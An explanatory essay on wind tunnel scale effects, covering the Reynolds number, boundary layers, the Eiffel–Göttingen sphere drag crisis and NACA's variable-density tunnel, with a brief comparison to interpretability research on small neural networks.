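# Wind tunnel scale effects and what small neural networks can show about large ones

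## Why a small copy can behave differently from the full-size thing

In a wind tunnel, a fan drives air through a duct past a stationary object so that engineers can measure the forces on it. They usually test a small-scale model of an aircraft or other body to learn about the full-size original. Air flows differently around small and large bodies of the same shape, so a force measured on the model and multiplied up for size and speed can be far from the force on the original. Aerodynamicists call this change in flow a scale effect, and they have studied scale effects since before the First World War.

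Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar problem. Many of their findings about how neural networks work internally come from networks far smaller than the ones people use, and they have to decide which of those findings also hold for the large ones.

### What engineers want from a scale model

In *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, Munk (1921), an engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US agency that later became NASA, defended tests on small copies against critics who thought tunnel results worthless for design. He wrote that flight tests are difficult and expensive, and were even harder in the first years of aviation. Experimenters therefore moved small copies through still air, often on the end of a whirling arm, and later held them fixed in a moving stream. Munk credited such tests with producing streamlined bodies of low resistance and good wing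 sections. But he conceded a good deal to the critics. He accepted that some results agreed with flight and others did not, that designers could never be quite sure which were which, and that on certain important questions the results would be "absolutely wrong".

Computers have not made wind tunnels redundant, although some critics in the 1980s expected them to, according to *Wind Tunnel Testing*, a chapter of an online textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Engineers came to use calculation and measurement together, partly because calculation is still weak where air turns turbulent or separates from a surface. Differences in size also cause the most trouble in these flows.

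### What a drag coefficient is for

The raw force on a scale model says little about an aircraft that is bigger and faster. Isaac Newton stated in 1687 that the forces on similar bodies grow with the density of the fluid, the square of the speed and the square of the body's length. Dividing the measured drag by those quantities removes their influence. The result is the drag coefficient, which NASA's *Drag Coefficient* writes as

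C_D = D / (½ρV² × A)

Here D is the drag, ρ the density of the air, V its speed and A a reference area, such as the frontal area of a sphere. The quantity ½ρV² is the dynamic pressure. The coefficient has no units, so one graph can show results for bodies of any size. If the coefficient were the same for the scale model and the aircraft, an engineer could measure it on the model and multiply it by the dynamic pressure and area of the aircraft to get the aircraft's drag.

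Whether a small copy has the same drag coefficient as the full-size object depends on what else affects the drag. Embry-Riddle's *Dimensional Analysis* considers a smooth sphere in slow air. The drag can depend on the air's density ρ, its speed V, its viscosity μ (internal friction) and the sphere's diameter d. Including the drag itself, that makes five quantities, whose units are all built from mass, length and time. A theorem of the physicist Edgar Buckingham then reduces the problem to five minus three, or two, quantities without units. These are the drag coefficient and the Reynolds number, ρVd/μ, so the drag coefficient depends only on the Reynolds number.

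The drag on a wing may also depend on the speed of sound, which brings the number of variables to five. Testing five values of each would take 3,125 runs at a single wing angle. Dimensional analysis reduces the five variables to two, so testing five values of each takes only 25 runs. But it doesn't show how the drag coefficient depends on those two variables. An engineer who applies a coefficient measured at one Reynolds number to another is assuming that the coefficient stays constant, which the analysis doesn't establish.

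### The Reynolds number and dynamic similarity

The general definition is

Re = density × speed × length / viscosity = ρVL/μ

where L is any agreed length of the body, such as a sphere's diameter, a wing's span or its chord (the distance from front edge to back edge). NASA derives it as a ratio of two forces. Air has inertia, so it takes force to speed it up or slow it down as it passes a body. Per unit of volume, that force is the density times the speed times the rate at which speed changes with distance. Speeds near the body change by something like V over a distance something like L, which makes the inertial force about ρV²/L. The frictional force per unit of volume is the viscosity times the second derivative of speed with respect to distance, or about μV/L². Dividing the first by the second gives

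(ρV²/L) / (μV/L²) = ρVL/μ = Re

Friction dominates at low Reynolds numbers, as when dust settles through air or a small steel ball sinks in heavy oil (both examples are from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Real Fluid Flow*). Aircraft wings typically operate at Reynolds numbers of several million, where inertia dominates.

The equation of motion explains why equal Reynolds numbers should produce equal flows. For steady flow at low speed it reads

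ρ(u·∇)u = −∇p + μ∇²u

with u the velocity of the air at each point and p its pressure. The left side is inertia, and the last term is friction. Now measure every length in units of L, every velocity in units of V and every pressure in units of ρV². The equation becomes

(u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

Density, speed, size and viscosity now appear in the equations only in combination, as the Reynolds number. The mathematical problem is therefore the same for any two bodies with the same shape and Reynolds number. The streamlines form the same pattern at different sizes, and the drag coefficients are equal. Engineers call this dynamic similarity.

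Munk reached the same conclusion without the equation. He imagined two similar bodies, each in its own fluid, and an observer at each with no outside units of measurement. Each observer uses the body's length as the unit of length, the mass of a body-sized cube of fluid as the unit of mass, and the speed of the oncoming stream as the unit of speed. Without friction, the observers would have nothing else to measure and could not tell their flows apart, so flows around similar bodies would always be similar. Friction adds one more number, the Reynolds number. Munk thought it would be remarkable for the motions to agree if this number differed between the two flows, but if it is the same, nothing remains that could make the motions differ.

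The argument depends on a complete list of the things that can differ. One addition is the compressibility of the air, which becomes important at high speed. NASA's *Similarity Parameters* accounts for it with the Mach number, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound, and warns against measuring a drag coefficient at 200 miles per hour and using it at twice the speed of sound. Below a Mach number of about 0.3, the effect is small. "Same shape" must also include surface roughness, and the air reaching the two bodies must be equally smooth.

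Munk's own example shows how far an ordinary test fell short. Take a scale model with a wingspan of 3 feet in a tunnel running at 60 miles per hour, or 88 feet per second. The aircraft has ten times the span and flies 1.5 times as fast. Both are in ordinary air, so density and viscosity cancel, and the aircraft's Reynolds number is 10 × 1.5 = 15 times that of the scale model. The viscosity of air divided by its density is about 0.0001433 square feet per second at 0 °C and normal pressure. With the span as the length, the scale model has a Reynolds number of 3 × 88 / 0.0001433, or about 1.84 million, and the aircraft one of about 27.6 million. (Munk's printed values are ten times smaller because the viscosity in the note is ten times too large. The ratio is unaffected.)

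### How friction matters at a Reynolds number of millions

A further factor of 15 in the ratio of inertia to friction can matter even though inertia outweighs friction by a factor of millions on both bodies. Munk noticed this apparent contradiction and traced it to the choice of length used to calculate the Reynolds number. Friction is negligible across a whole wingspan, but close to the wing's surface, air that is almost at rest lies next to air moving at nearly full flight speed. The relevant Reynolds number is much lower over such small distances, and the flow there determines the character of the whole flow.

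Air touching a surface sticks to it, and the air's speed rises from zero at the surface to almost its full value a short distance out. This thin region is called the boundary layer. Embry-Riddle's *Boundary Layer Flows* recounts how Ludwig Prandtl showed, at the start of the twentieth century, that the effects of friction in low-viscosity fluids are mostly confined to this layer. The air further out flows as if the edge of the layer were the solid surface, so a change in the layer acts like a change in the shape of the body.

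A boundary layer can be laminar, with air sliding along in smooth sheets that do not mix, or turbulent, with eddies carrying fast air towards the surface and slow air away from it. Osborne Reynolds, the British engineer after whom the Reynolds number is named, made the difference visible in 1883 by feeding a thread of dye into water running through a tube. The thread stayed whole at low speed and broke up at high speed. The flow was always laminar below a Reynolds number of 2,100, calculated using the tube's diameter, and always turbulent above 40,000, whatever combination of speed, size, density and viscosity produced it. Between those values, the outcome depended on how smoothly the water entered the tube.

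On a smooth surface in open air, the boundary layer starts out laminar at the front edge and usually turns turbulent where the Reynolds number, with distance from that edge as the length, reaches about 500,000. If the chord of Munk's two wings is a sixth of the span, it measures 6 inches on the scale model and 5 feet on the aircraft. In the tunnel the layer would stay laminar for almost 10 inches, which is longer than the model's whole chord. On the aircraft it would turn turbulent after about 6.5 inches, leaving nearly nine tenths of the chord under a turbulent layer. Real wings depart from this rule because curvature, roughness and disturbances in the air shift the point of change. Still, two wings of identical shape can carry different kinds of flow only because they differ in size and speed. This is a regime change, a switch from one kind of behaviour to another, and measurements made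 entirely in one regime do not show what happens in the other.

The kind of boundary layer matters most towards the back of a body. Over the front of a wing, the pressure falls in the direction of flow, which speeds up the air. Further back, the pressure rises again and slows the air. The air nearest the surface has already lost most of its speed to friction. If the pressure rises too steeply, this slow air stops and then reverses, and the boundary layer leaves the surface, which is called separation. A broad, churning wake forms behind the separation point, and drag rises sharply. On a wing at a steep angle to the stream, separation also causes a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift.

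A turbulent boundary layer stays attached to the surface longer because its eddies keep bringing fast air down to it, but it also creates more skin friction. A scale model with a laminar layer can therefore have too little skin friction and too large a wake, so no single correction factor works for every shape. In Embry-Riddle's tests of one wing at two Reynolds numbers, the wing at the higher number reached a steeper angle and a greater maximum force before it stalled. The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere drops abruptly between Reynolds numbers of about 300,000 and 400,000. Golf balls have dimples because the roughness makes the layer turbulent early, which shrinks the wake.

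### Ways to close the gap

The formula for the Reynolds number has four quantities in it, and an engineer can try to change any of them.

The most direct method is to build a bigger model, up to full size. The tunnel must grow too, because its walls disturb the flow if the model fills too much of it. Embry-Riddle gives typical limits of 5% of the tunnel's cross-section for the model's frontal area and 70% of the tunnel's width for its span. Munk's aircraft, with its 30-foot span, would need a tunnel at least 43 feet wide. NACA had one by 1931, with a test section of 30 by 60 feet. The largest test section at NASA's Ames Research Center, 80 by 120 feet, has held a real F-18 fighter, but a large airliner, with a wingspan of about 200 feet, does not fit. Power is also an obstacle, because at a fixed speed the power needed grows with the square of the tunnel's diameter.

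Running the tunnel faster to make up for a smaller model fails sooner. To match the aircraft in Munk's example, the tenth-scale copy would need air at 900 miles per hour, 15 times the original tunnel speed. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of speed, so the load on the small wing would rise 225-fold, and the power, which grows with the cube, would rise more than 3,000-fold. The flow would also be supersonic, so it would no longer represent an aircraft that flies at 90 miles per hour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing* (2002) gives a more modern example. To test an aircraft that takes off at about 200 miles per hour in a tunnel with ordinary air and a top speed of 200, the model would have to be full size.

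Another way to raise the Reynolds number is to use a fluid with a lower ratio of viscosity to density. Munk put this ratio for water at a thirteenth of the value for air, but water is so dense that the power to drive it through a large tunnel would be hardly affordable, and no scale model could withstand the forces. Carbon dioxide is only slightly better than air, too little to justify sealing a tunnel to hold it. Cooling a gas works better, because its viscosity falls and, at a given pressure, its density rises. Some modern tunnels run on very cold nitrogen under pressure, but their equipment and scale models must work at those temperatures.

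Munk proposed compressing the air, and NACA built its variable-density tunnel on that principle. Compression raises the density of air but leaves its viscosity almost unchanged, so fifteen atmospheres at the original 60 miles per hour would make up the whole factor of 15. The load on the model would rise 15-fold instead of 225-fold, because at constant speed the force grows only in proportion to the density. Strength still sets a limit, and the tunnel needs heavy steel walls. Engineers still use the method. Kandias and Miller (2023) tested a one-eighth-scale rotor for a proposed type of city aircraft in a high-pressure chamber, where they could vary density independently. Varying density also lets engineers separate the effects of the Reynolds and Mach numbers, which change together when the speed changes in an ordinary tunnel. Fiddes, Kirby and colleagues did this in *Investigations into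 the effects of scale and compressibility on lift and drag*, using a British tunnel that runs at one to three atmospheres.

Tests of fast aircraft need to match both the Reynolds number and the Mach number, but often can't. Matching the Mach number largely fixes the tunnel's speed, so engineers can make up for the copy's small size only by changing the state of the gas. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the usual compromises. At low speed, engineers match the Reynolds number and neglect the Mach number. At high speed, they match the Mach number and accept a Reynolds number that is too low, provided it is above about a million. They also "trip" the boundary layer, using a strip of roughness or something similar to make it turbulent. They then estimate the remaining error from calculations and flight tests.

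### Small neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set up a training process in which an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the network's outputs on many examples. A language model is a neural network trained on text, initially to predict the next word or piece of a word. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and today's frontier models have many billions of parameters.

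Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers of neural networks design the training but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Sharkey and colleagues consider an explanation successful if researchers can use it to predict what the network will do, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve something else useful, such as controlling the network. One common approach is to divide the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and check the hypothesis. The first step is already hard, because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. So does an attention head, the component of a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another.

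A toy network is a very small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can analyse it fully. One well-known example learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It represented numbers by sines and cosines, in effect as positions around a circle, and added them by combining rotations, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 12. Researchers recognised this method only after they had analysed the network's internal workings.

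A toy network can train in minutes or hours on a single machine, so a researcher can train many of them and change one thing at a time, which would be too expensive with a frontier model. Researchers can also look inside a toy network, whereas several leading companies keep the parameters of their best systems private and let outsiders only query them. The strongest reason to study small networks is that researchers may be able to analyse them completely. With few enough parts, a researcher can check an explanation against everything the network does, while work on a large language model usually covers a small fraction of its behaviour.

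A toy network resembles a frontier model much less closely than a wind tunnel model resembles an aircraft. The wind tunnel model reproduces the aircraft's shape as exactly as its makers can manage. A toy network may have one layer where a frontier model has dozens, and it usually learns from different data and performs a task that its designers invented. Small language models, trained on ordinary text, are closer to frontier models but harder to analyse completely. The clock-face network learned only addition, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic from text along with everything else, and may well do it differently.

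## Eiffel, Göttingen and the drag of a sphere, 1912 to 1914

A sphere is about the simplest body to test in a wind tunnel, because it has no angle to set and no fine detail for a model-maker to get wrong. Yet in 1912 laboratories in Paris and Göttingen found that their values for its drag coefficient differed by more than a factor of two. The disagreement led to the discovery of the drag crisis, the sudden fall in the drag coefficient of a sphere or cylinder above a critical Reynolds number.

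### The two laboratories

Gustave Eiffel left business in 1893 and later used his tower to study air resistance. From 1903 he dropped plates, cones and spheres down a vertical cable 115 metres high, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second, while a stylus recorded the force of the air on them. In 1909 he opened a wind tunnel at the foot of the tower. A 50-horsepower motor drew air through a test section 1.5 metres square at 18 metres per second. Wesfreid (2020), in *La tour Eiffel*, counts more than 5,000 tests in this tunnel before noise and the redevelopment of the district closed it in 1911. Eiffel, then 79, rebuilt the tunnel at Auteuil, in the west of Paris, with a test section 2 metres square and speeds of up to 30 metres per second.

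The Göttingen laboratory began as a three-year project to improve airships. It opened in 1908 in a small hut on the edge of town, with Ludwig Prandtl as director. *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (Eckert, 2017) traces his interest in separation to a factory job in 1901, when he had to find out why a system for sucking up wood shavings used too much power. Air was separating from the walls where narrow tubes opened into wider ones. Prandtl fixed the tubes but kept wondering why the air did not follow the wall. He explained it in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity* (1904) with the theory of the boundary layer, in which rising pressure along a surface makes the layer separate.

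His assistant Georg Fuhrmann then measured the pressures on six airship shapes in the tunnel and compared them with calculations for air without friction. The two agreed closely around the front of each model but differed at the stern, where the flow separated, by an amount that depended on the shape. Fuhrmann concluded that drag came from friction along the skin and from the wake behind the body. The Göttingen group now had a working theory of drag as well as a tunnel, but the theory covered only laminar boundary layers.

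### An "obvious" error

Around 1911 Eiffel published a drag coefficient of 0.187 for a sphere. The following year Otto Föppl, a researcher at Göttingen, compared Eiffel's results with Göttingen's and concluded that Eiffel's figure was far too low. Föppl gave the true value as 0.44 and thought Eiffel's was probably a misprint, as the American physicist Dryden recounts in *Reduction of Turbulence in Wind Tunnels*.

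Later accounts differ on the size of the gap. Dryden calls Göttingen's 0.44 "nearly three times as great" as Eiffel's 0.187, although the ratio is 2.35. Wesfreid says Göttingen's values were twice Eiffel's, and according to Eckert the Göttingen group suspected that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2. That would have been an easy mistake, since some experimenters of the time divided the drag by ρV² and others by ½ρV². But doubling 0.187 gives 0.374, which is still 15% short of 0.44, so a missing factor of 2 would have explained most of the disagreement but not all.

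Eiffel answered before the end of 1912 with a note in the *Comptes Rendus*, the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences. He had tested spheres of several diameters over a range of speeds. His drag coefficients agreed with Göttingen's at low speeds but fell by about half above a critical speed. That speed was about 12 metres per second for a sphere 16.2 centimetres across, and lower for larger spheres. A drawing from his book of 1914, *Essais d'une sphère suspendue à des fils, soufflerie Eiffel*, shows one way he measured the drag. He hung the sphere on wires in the air stream and used a telescope to read how far the air pushed it back.

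The drag coefficient falls so much that drag can decrease as the air speeds up, when it would usually increase. At 12 metres per second, the 16.2-centimetre sphere has a drag of about 0.80 newtons with a coefficient of 0.44, but only 0.34 newtons with a coefficient of 0.187. At the lower coefficient, the air would have to reach about 18 metres per second for the drag to return to 0.80 newtons.

The claim that the Russian aerodynamicist Nikolay Zhukovsky observed the effect before Eiffel is at best unproven. Some accounts say that he did, and that he guessed that the point where the air left the sphere depended on the air's speed, which would anticipate part of Prandtl's explanation. But they usually cite a 1938 edition of his collected works, which by itself does not date the observation, and Dryden, Eckert and Wesfreid all begin the story with Eiffel.

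### The Reynolds number of Eiffel's critical speed

At 15 °C the viscosity of air divided by its density is about 0.0000146 square metres per second. The Reynolds number at which Eiffel's sphere changed regime was therefore

Re = 12 × 0.162 / 0.0000146 ≈ 133,000

The same calculation shows what each tunnel could have reached with a sphere of this size. The Göttingen speeds are Wesfreid's figures for the tunnel before and after its conversion.

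| Air speed | Metres per second | Reynolds number of a 16.2 cm sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Göttingen, original tunnel | 10 | 111,000 |
| Eiffel's critical speed | 12 | 133,000 |
| Eiffel, first tunnel, top speed | 18 | 200,000 |
| Göttingen, after conversion | 23 | 255,000 |
| Eiffel, Auteuil, top speed | 30 | 333,000 |

In its original form, the Göttingen tunnel would have been slightly too slow to show the fall in drag, and Wesfreid attributes the disagreement to this. Air speed cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger sphere compensates for slower air. If only the Reynolds number mattered, a sphere a little over 19 centimetres across would have shown the fall at 10 metres per second.

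Eiffel's figure of 133,000 is also well below modern measurements on smooth spheres in smooth air, which put the fall in drag at about 300,000 or above. The most likely reason is that the air in Eiffel's tunnel was already unsteady when it reached the sphere. NC State's *MAE253 Lab 2 Handout* (2019), written for students who repeat the experiment, notes that the critical Reynolds number falls as the tunnel's turbulence increases. Later engineers used spheres to gauge a tunnel's turbulence for this reason, as Dryden, Schubauer and colleagues did in *Measurements of Intensity and Scale of Wind-Tunnel Turbulence*. The wires that held Eiffel's sphere may also have disturbed the flow. In perfectly smooth air at 10 metres per second, the Göttingen group would have needed a sphere about 44 centimetres across to reach a Reynolds number of 300,000.

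### How Göttingen reproduced the effect

Prandtl's group set out to observe the fall itself. One way was to speed up the air. Prandtl visited Auteuil in October 1913 with his former student Theodore von Kármán, and Eiffel afterwards sent him the plans of his fan. According to Wesfreid, Prandtl then modified the Göttingen tunnel, raised its speed from 10 to 23 metres per second, and confirmed Eiffel's result. Eckert instead mentions that the group inserted a nozzle into the tunnel. A nozzle speeds up air by forcing the same flow through a smaller opening, so the two accounts are compatible, and the group may well have used both methods.

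Carl Wieselsberger, another member of the group, got Eiffel's low values by disturbing the air. He either stretched an open-mesh screen across the stream in front of the sphere or fixed a ring of wire to the sphere, in a plane at right angles to the wind. Dryden calls this work the first clue to the explanation. In 1914 Prandtl used smoke to show that such a "trip wire" made the wake smaller. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published a photograph from the same year, titled *Laminar flow on a sphere in the 1st Göttinger Wind Tunnel*.

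The wire is better evidence of the cause than the faster tunnel. Raising the speed changes the Reynolds number of the whole flow, and a sceptic could still attribute the fall in drag to anything that happens at high speed. Adding a thin ring of wire lowers the drag by changing the surface at one place, while the speed, the air and the sphere's diameter stay the same. The screen also lowers the drag, but it is a less precise test because it disturbs all the air that reaches the sphere.

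These experiments also showed that a sphere's drag coefficient depends on the roughness of its surface and the turbulence of the stream, as well as on the Reynolds number. The old measurements made sense once these two omitted factors were included. In a later NACA investigation, *The Resistance of Spheres in Wind Tunnels and in Air*, Bacon and Reid could explain nearly all the disagreements between earlier experiments and found that Reynolds's law held.

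### Why turbulence lowers the drag

The explanation starts from a flow with no friction at all. Let θ be the angle around the sphere from the point that faces the wind. In frictionless flow, the air moves over the surface at a speed of 1.5 V sin θ, and the pressure p on the surface follows from

(p − p₀) / (½ρV²) = 1 − 2.25 sin²θ

where p₀ is the pressure far from the sphere. The right-hand side is 1 at the front (θ = 0°), falls to −1.25 at the widest part (θ = 90°) and climbs back to 1 at the rear (θ = 180°). The high pressure at the rear pushes the sphere forwards exactly as hard as the high pressure at the front pushes it back. The drag is zero.

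In real air, the boundary layer separates before it reaches the rear of the sphere. A laminar layer separates at about 90 degrees, close to the widest part. The pressure behind the separation point does not recover, so it cannot balance the pressure on the front. Nearly all the drag of a sphere at these Reynolds numbers comes from this pressure difference rather than from skin friction.

A turbulent boundary layer stays attached longer, as it does on a wing, and both Dryden and Prandtl attribute this to mixing by eddies. In Dryden's explanation, the eddies carry fast air towards the surface. Prandtl's explanation, as Eckert describes it, emphasises the other side of the layer, where the eddies draw in air from the wake and so keep the flow against the surface.

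According to Wesfreid, the separation line, where the air leaves the sphere's surface, moves back from about 90 to nearly 130 degrees. On a sphere of radius R, a separation line at angle θ has a radius of R sin θ, so the wake starts with a fraction sin²θ of the sphere's frontal area. This fraction falls from 1 at 90 degrees to 0.59 at 130 degrees. The drag coefficient falls further, from 0.44 to 0.187 (43% of its old value), because the pressure inside the narrower wake is also higher, as the air slows down more and regains more of its pressure before it leaves the surface.

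The flow regime around a sphere depends on whether the boundary layer turns turbulent before it separates from the surface, and it changes suddenly when that order reverses. The layer thickens as it moves back from the front of the sphere, and it turns turbulent when a Reynolds number based on its thickness and the speed at its outer edge becomes large enough. In faster air this happens closer to the front. The place where a laminar layer separates hardly moves with speed, because it depends on how the pressure varies around the sphere. In slow air the layer separates first and breaks into eddies only in the wake, too late to delay separation. Once the layer turns turbulent ahead of the separation line, it can stay attached well past the widest part of the sphere, and the drag drops.

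Wieselsberger's wire causes the same change at a lower speed. It has to sit ahead of the point where the laminar layer would separate, so that the air behind it is turbulent before it meets the steepest rise in pressure. The wire adds a little drag of its own and the turbulent layer creates more skin friction, but on a sphere the narrower wake reduces drag by much more than these two effects add. A slender airship already has a thin wake and most of its drag is friction, so the same wire would normally increase the total.

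Prandtl's account explains what a turbulent boundary layer does to the drag, but not how a smooth layer becomes turbulent. Dryden wrote that this breakdown was "not yet fully understood" and offered a guess. Air speed at the outer edge of the layer fluctuates, and where the air slows, the pressure rises. If the layer is thick enough, this rise could briefly reverse the flow next to the surface and start an eddy, much as separation does on a larger scale. He had not yet checked the idea mathematically.

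Wesfreid writes that, as of 2020, nobody had fully explained how the flow behaves near the critical speed, where it is intermittent and can settle in either of two states. Sideways forces can also act on the sphere. Few computer simulations reach high enough Reynolds numbers to help, and experimenters struggle to control the slight roughness and unsteadiness that trigger the change.

### What careful tests at low speed would have found

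Both laboratories had measured the drag correctly, but they mistakenly treated the drag coefficient, 0.187 in one case and 0.44 in the other, as a fixed property of the sphere. Each figure held only on one side of a critical speed.

More careful work below that speed would not have exposed the mistake. If the Göttingen group had built a better balance and repeated its tests a hundred times at speeds up to 10 metres per second, the results would have clustered more tightly around 0.44. Plotting them against speed would not have helped much either, because the coefficient of a smooth sphere stays between about 0.4 and 0.5 from a Reynolds number of about 1,000 almost up to the crisis. An engineer could reasonably have taken such consistency over a more than hundredfold range as proof that the coefficient was constant. Using 0.44 for the 16.2-centimetre sphere at 30 metres per second, the engineer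 would have predicted a drag of 5.0 newtons, whereas Eiffel's coefficient gives 2.1.

Other work could have raised a suspicion. Reynolds's pipe experiments of 1883 had already shown a flow changing regime as the Reynolds number rose. At a Göttingen seminar in the winter of 1907 to 1908, Fuhrmann spoke on boundary layers and vortex shedding, and Heinrich Blasius, another of Prandtl's students, spoke on turbulent flow. Together these two subjects explain the drag crisis, and the seminar covered both four years before Föppl took Eiffel's figure for a misprint. Prandtl extended his theory to turbulent boundary layers only after Eiffel's reply.

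## The variable-density tunnel: matching flight with compressed air

By 1920 aerodynamicists knew that a scale model tested at too low a Reynolds number could be in a different flow regime from the full-size aircraft, and that their tunnels fell far short of the Reynolds numbers of flight. Wladimir Margoulis, a Russian-born aerodynamicist who had directed Eiffel's laboratory and then worked for NACA in Paris, put the Reynolds number of a typical one-tenth-scale test at between a fifteenth and a twenty-fifth of the value in flight in *A New Method of Testing Models in Wind Tunnels* (1921). As a result, he wrote, the bracing wires on a scale model had twice as much drag as they should in proportion and the struts five times as much, while the wings produced 30% less lift. He concluded that designers could make no practical use of such results.

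Munk was less severe, but in the 1921 note that proposed a compressed-air tunnel, he added the complaint that few useful tests were left for ordinary tunnels. The theory of frictionless flow was almost complete, and experimenters had already done the tests relevant to it. The questions designers still needed to answer involved friction. Ordinary tunnels exaggerated its effects, and using compressed air would remove the exaggeration.

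### Why high pressure saves power

Munk also had to show that NACA could afford such a tunnel. Let P be the air pressure, V the air speed and D the diameter of the test section. The scale model's size is proportional to D and the air's density to P, so

Reynolds number ∝ D V P

dynamic pressure ∝ V² P

fan power ∝ D² V³ P

Power is proportional to D²V³P because the volume of air passing each second is proportional to D²V, and the kinetic energy per unit volume is proportional to V²P.

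The aircraft determines the Reynolds number that the tunnel has to reach. Munk held the dynamic pressure fixed as well, because it sets the load on the scale model, and heavier loads need thicker supports, which disturb the air. If V²P is constant, then

V ∝ P^(−1/2)

Substituting this into the Reynolds number, which is also constant, gives

D ∝ 1/(VP) ∝ P^(−1/2)

and the fan power becomes

D² V³ P ∝ P^(−1) × P^(−3/2) × P = P^(−3/2)

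At 20 atmospheres, a tunnel can therefore be about 4.5 times narrower and run 4.5 times slower than one at normal pressure, and its fan needs about a ninetieth of the power. The tunnel that NACA built had a test section 5 feet across and originally ran at 75 feet per second with a 250-horsepower motor. By Munk's rule, a tunnel at normal pressure with the same Reynolds number and the same load on the scale model would need a test section 22 feet across, a speed of about 230 miles per hour and about 22,000 horsepower, nearly three times the 8,000 horsepower of NACA's full-scale tunnel of 1931.

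The total weight of the walls also falls as the pressure rises. It is proportional to D³P, which works out as P^(−1/2), so a smaller tunnel at higher pressure needs less steel even though its walls are thicker. The energy needed to fill the tunnel falls slightly too, as P^(−1/4). Munk named several practical limits on raising the pressure. Strong tanks are hard to build, and model-makers cannot give a very small scale model the correct shape. At extreme pressures air stops behaving as an ideal gas and its viscosity rises, which cancels the benefit.

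Munk worked out one ambitious case, an airship 655 feet long flying at 95 miles per hour. At 100 atmospheres, a one-hundredth-scale model would match the airship's Reynolds number at the same speed, in a tunnel only 2 feet across with a fan of about 1,000 horsepower. The density is a hundred times greater and the length a hundred times smaller, so the changes cancel. Munk thought engineers could build this tunnel, but the tank NACA ordered was for 20 atmospheres.

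### Whether Margoulis was first

Margoulis published the idea of a pressurised tunnel in the British journal *Aeronautics* on 9 December 1920, five months before Munk's note. He wanted to fill a sealed tunnel with carbon dioxide at about 15 times normal pressure and cool it to −20 °C. He calculated that this would cut the fan power by a factor of 1,088 for a tunnel of given diameter and Reynolds number.

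Most of that saving comes from the pressure. In Margoulis's formula, power falls with the square of the pressure, which accounts for a factor of 225. Replacing air with carbon dioxide and cooling the gas contribute further factors of about 4.2 and 1.16. Compressed air alone would have given him nearly all of the benefit, although he presented the choice of gas as the centre of his method.

Munk had a private claim that was two months older. On 7 October 1920 he wrote from Germany to Jerome Hunsaker, a US Navy officer, that he had found a "perfectly new manner" of raising the Reynolds number eightfold or even elevenfold at no extra cost. He was looking for work in America and declined to explain the method until someone employed him, so the letter proves only that he had an idea. It appears in *Building a Research Establishment*, a chapter of NASA's documentary history of aerodynamics. The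 chapter's commentary treats the question of which man had his idea first as impossible to settle. That seems right, though Margoulis has the better claim in print.

Like Munk, Edward Warner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favored air over carbon dioxide. He read Margoulis's plan and advised NACA in March 1921 to use compressed air. This would give up some of the theoretical advantage, but the tunnel would be simpler to build and would not have to be perfectly leak-proof. According to NASA's *Max M. Munk*, the principle was already known when Munk proposed it, but nobody had used it.

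### The tank at Langley Field

NACA built the tunnel at its laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia. In October 1921 the laboratory's chief physicist, Frederick Norton, complained to headquarters that three draftsmen were spending almost all their time on the design with few results, because Munk had no clear idea of what he wanted and did not want anything Norton suggested. A local shipyard delivered the steel tank by rail in February 1922.

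Sources date the tunnel's opening differently because some use its first operation and others its completion. The *Eighth Annual Report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1922) records that the staff ran the tunnel for the first time before the whole committee on 19 October 1922. NASA and the National Park Service's *Variable Density Tunnel* also say it began operating in 1922, while Jacobs and Abbott's *The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel* dates its completion to March 1923.

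The tunnel's outer tank looked like a large boiler and was built much like one, from riveted steel plates. It could hold a pressure of 21 atmospheres and weighed about 100 tons with its contents. A complete wind tunnel fitted inside it. Air passed through the 5-foot test section, turned around at the end of the tank and came back through a ring-shaped passage around the central one. Compressors took about 70 minutes to fill the tank to 20 atmospheres. From 1927, NACA emptied the tank through an 11-inch tunnel, using the escaping air for brief tests near the speed of sound.

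Nobody could reach the scale model or the instruments during a run, so the crew had to work the balance from outside. The balance used three beams to measure lift, drag and pitching moment (the tendency of the air to tip the nose up or down). Electric motors moved the weights on the beams, and the crew watched the scale model and read the balance through small windows. Two observers and a recorder ran each test. They chose the air speed so that the counters on the beams showed the coefficients directly or in simple multiples.

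The balance usually held a metal wing with a 30-inch span and a 5-inch chord. A machine cut it from a template accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and workers then polished it by hand. At 20 atmospheres and just under 70 feet per second, the wing's Reynolds number, based on its chord, was about 3 million.

In August 1927 a fire destroyed the wooden tunnel but left the tank mostly unharmed. NACA rebuilt the interior with fireproof materials by April 1928, this time with an open test section, where the air crosses a gap without walls. This version vibrated too much and its air speed was unsteady. NACA finished another reconstruction in December 1930, which restored the walls and stiffened the whole structure. The air speed now varied by no more than half a per cent across the width of the largest scale model.

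### The Sperry Messenger

A tunnel with adjustable pressure allows a simple test of scale effect. An experimenter can keep the same scale model on the same supports, hold the air speed nearly constant, and change only the density of the air.

The first complete aircraft tested this way was the Sperry Messenger, a small US Army biplane with a 20-foot span. In *The Air Forces on a Model of the Sperry Messenger Airplane*, Munk and Diehl describe testing a one-tenth-scale model at five pressures from 1 to 20 atmospheres. The Reynolds number rose from 189,000 to 3.4 million, about the value for the real aircraft at 90 miles per hour.

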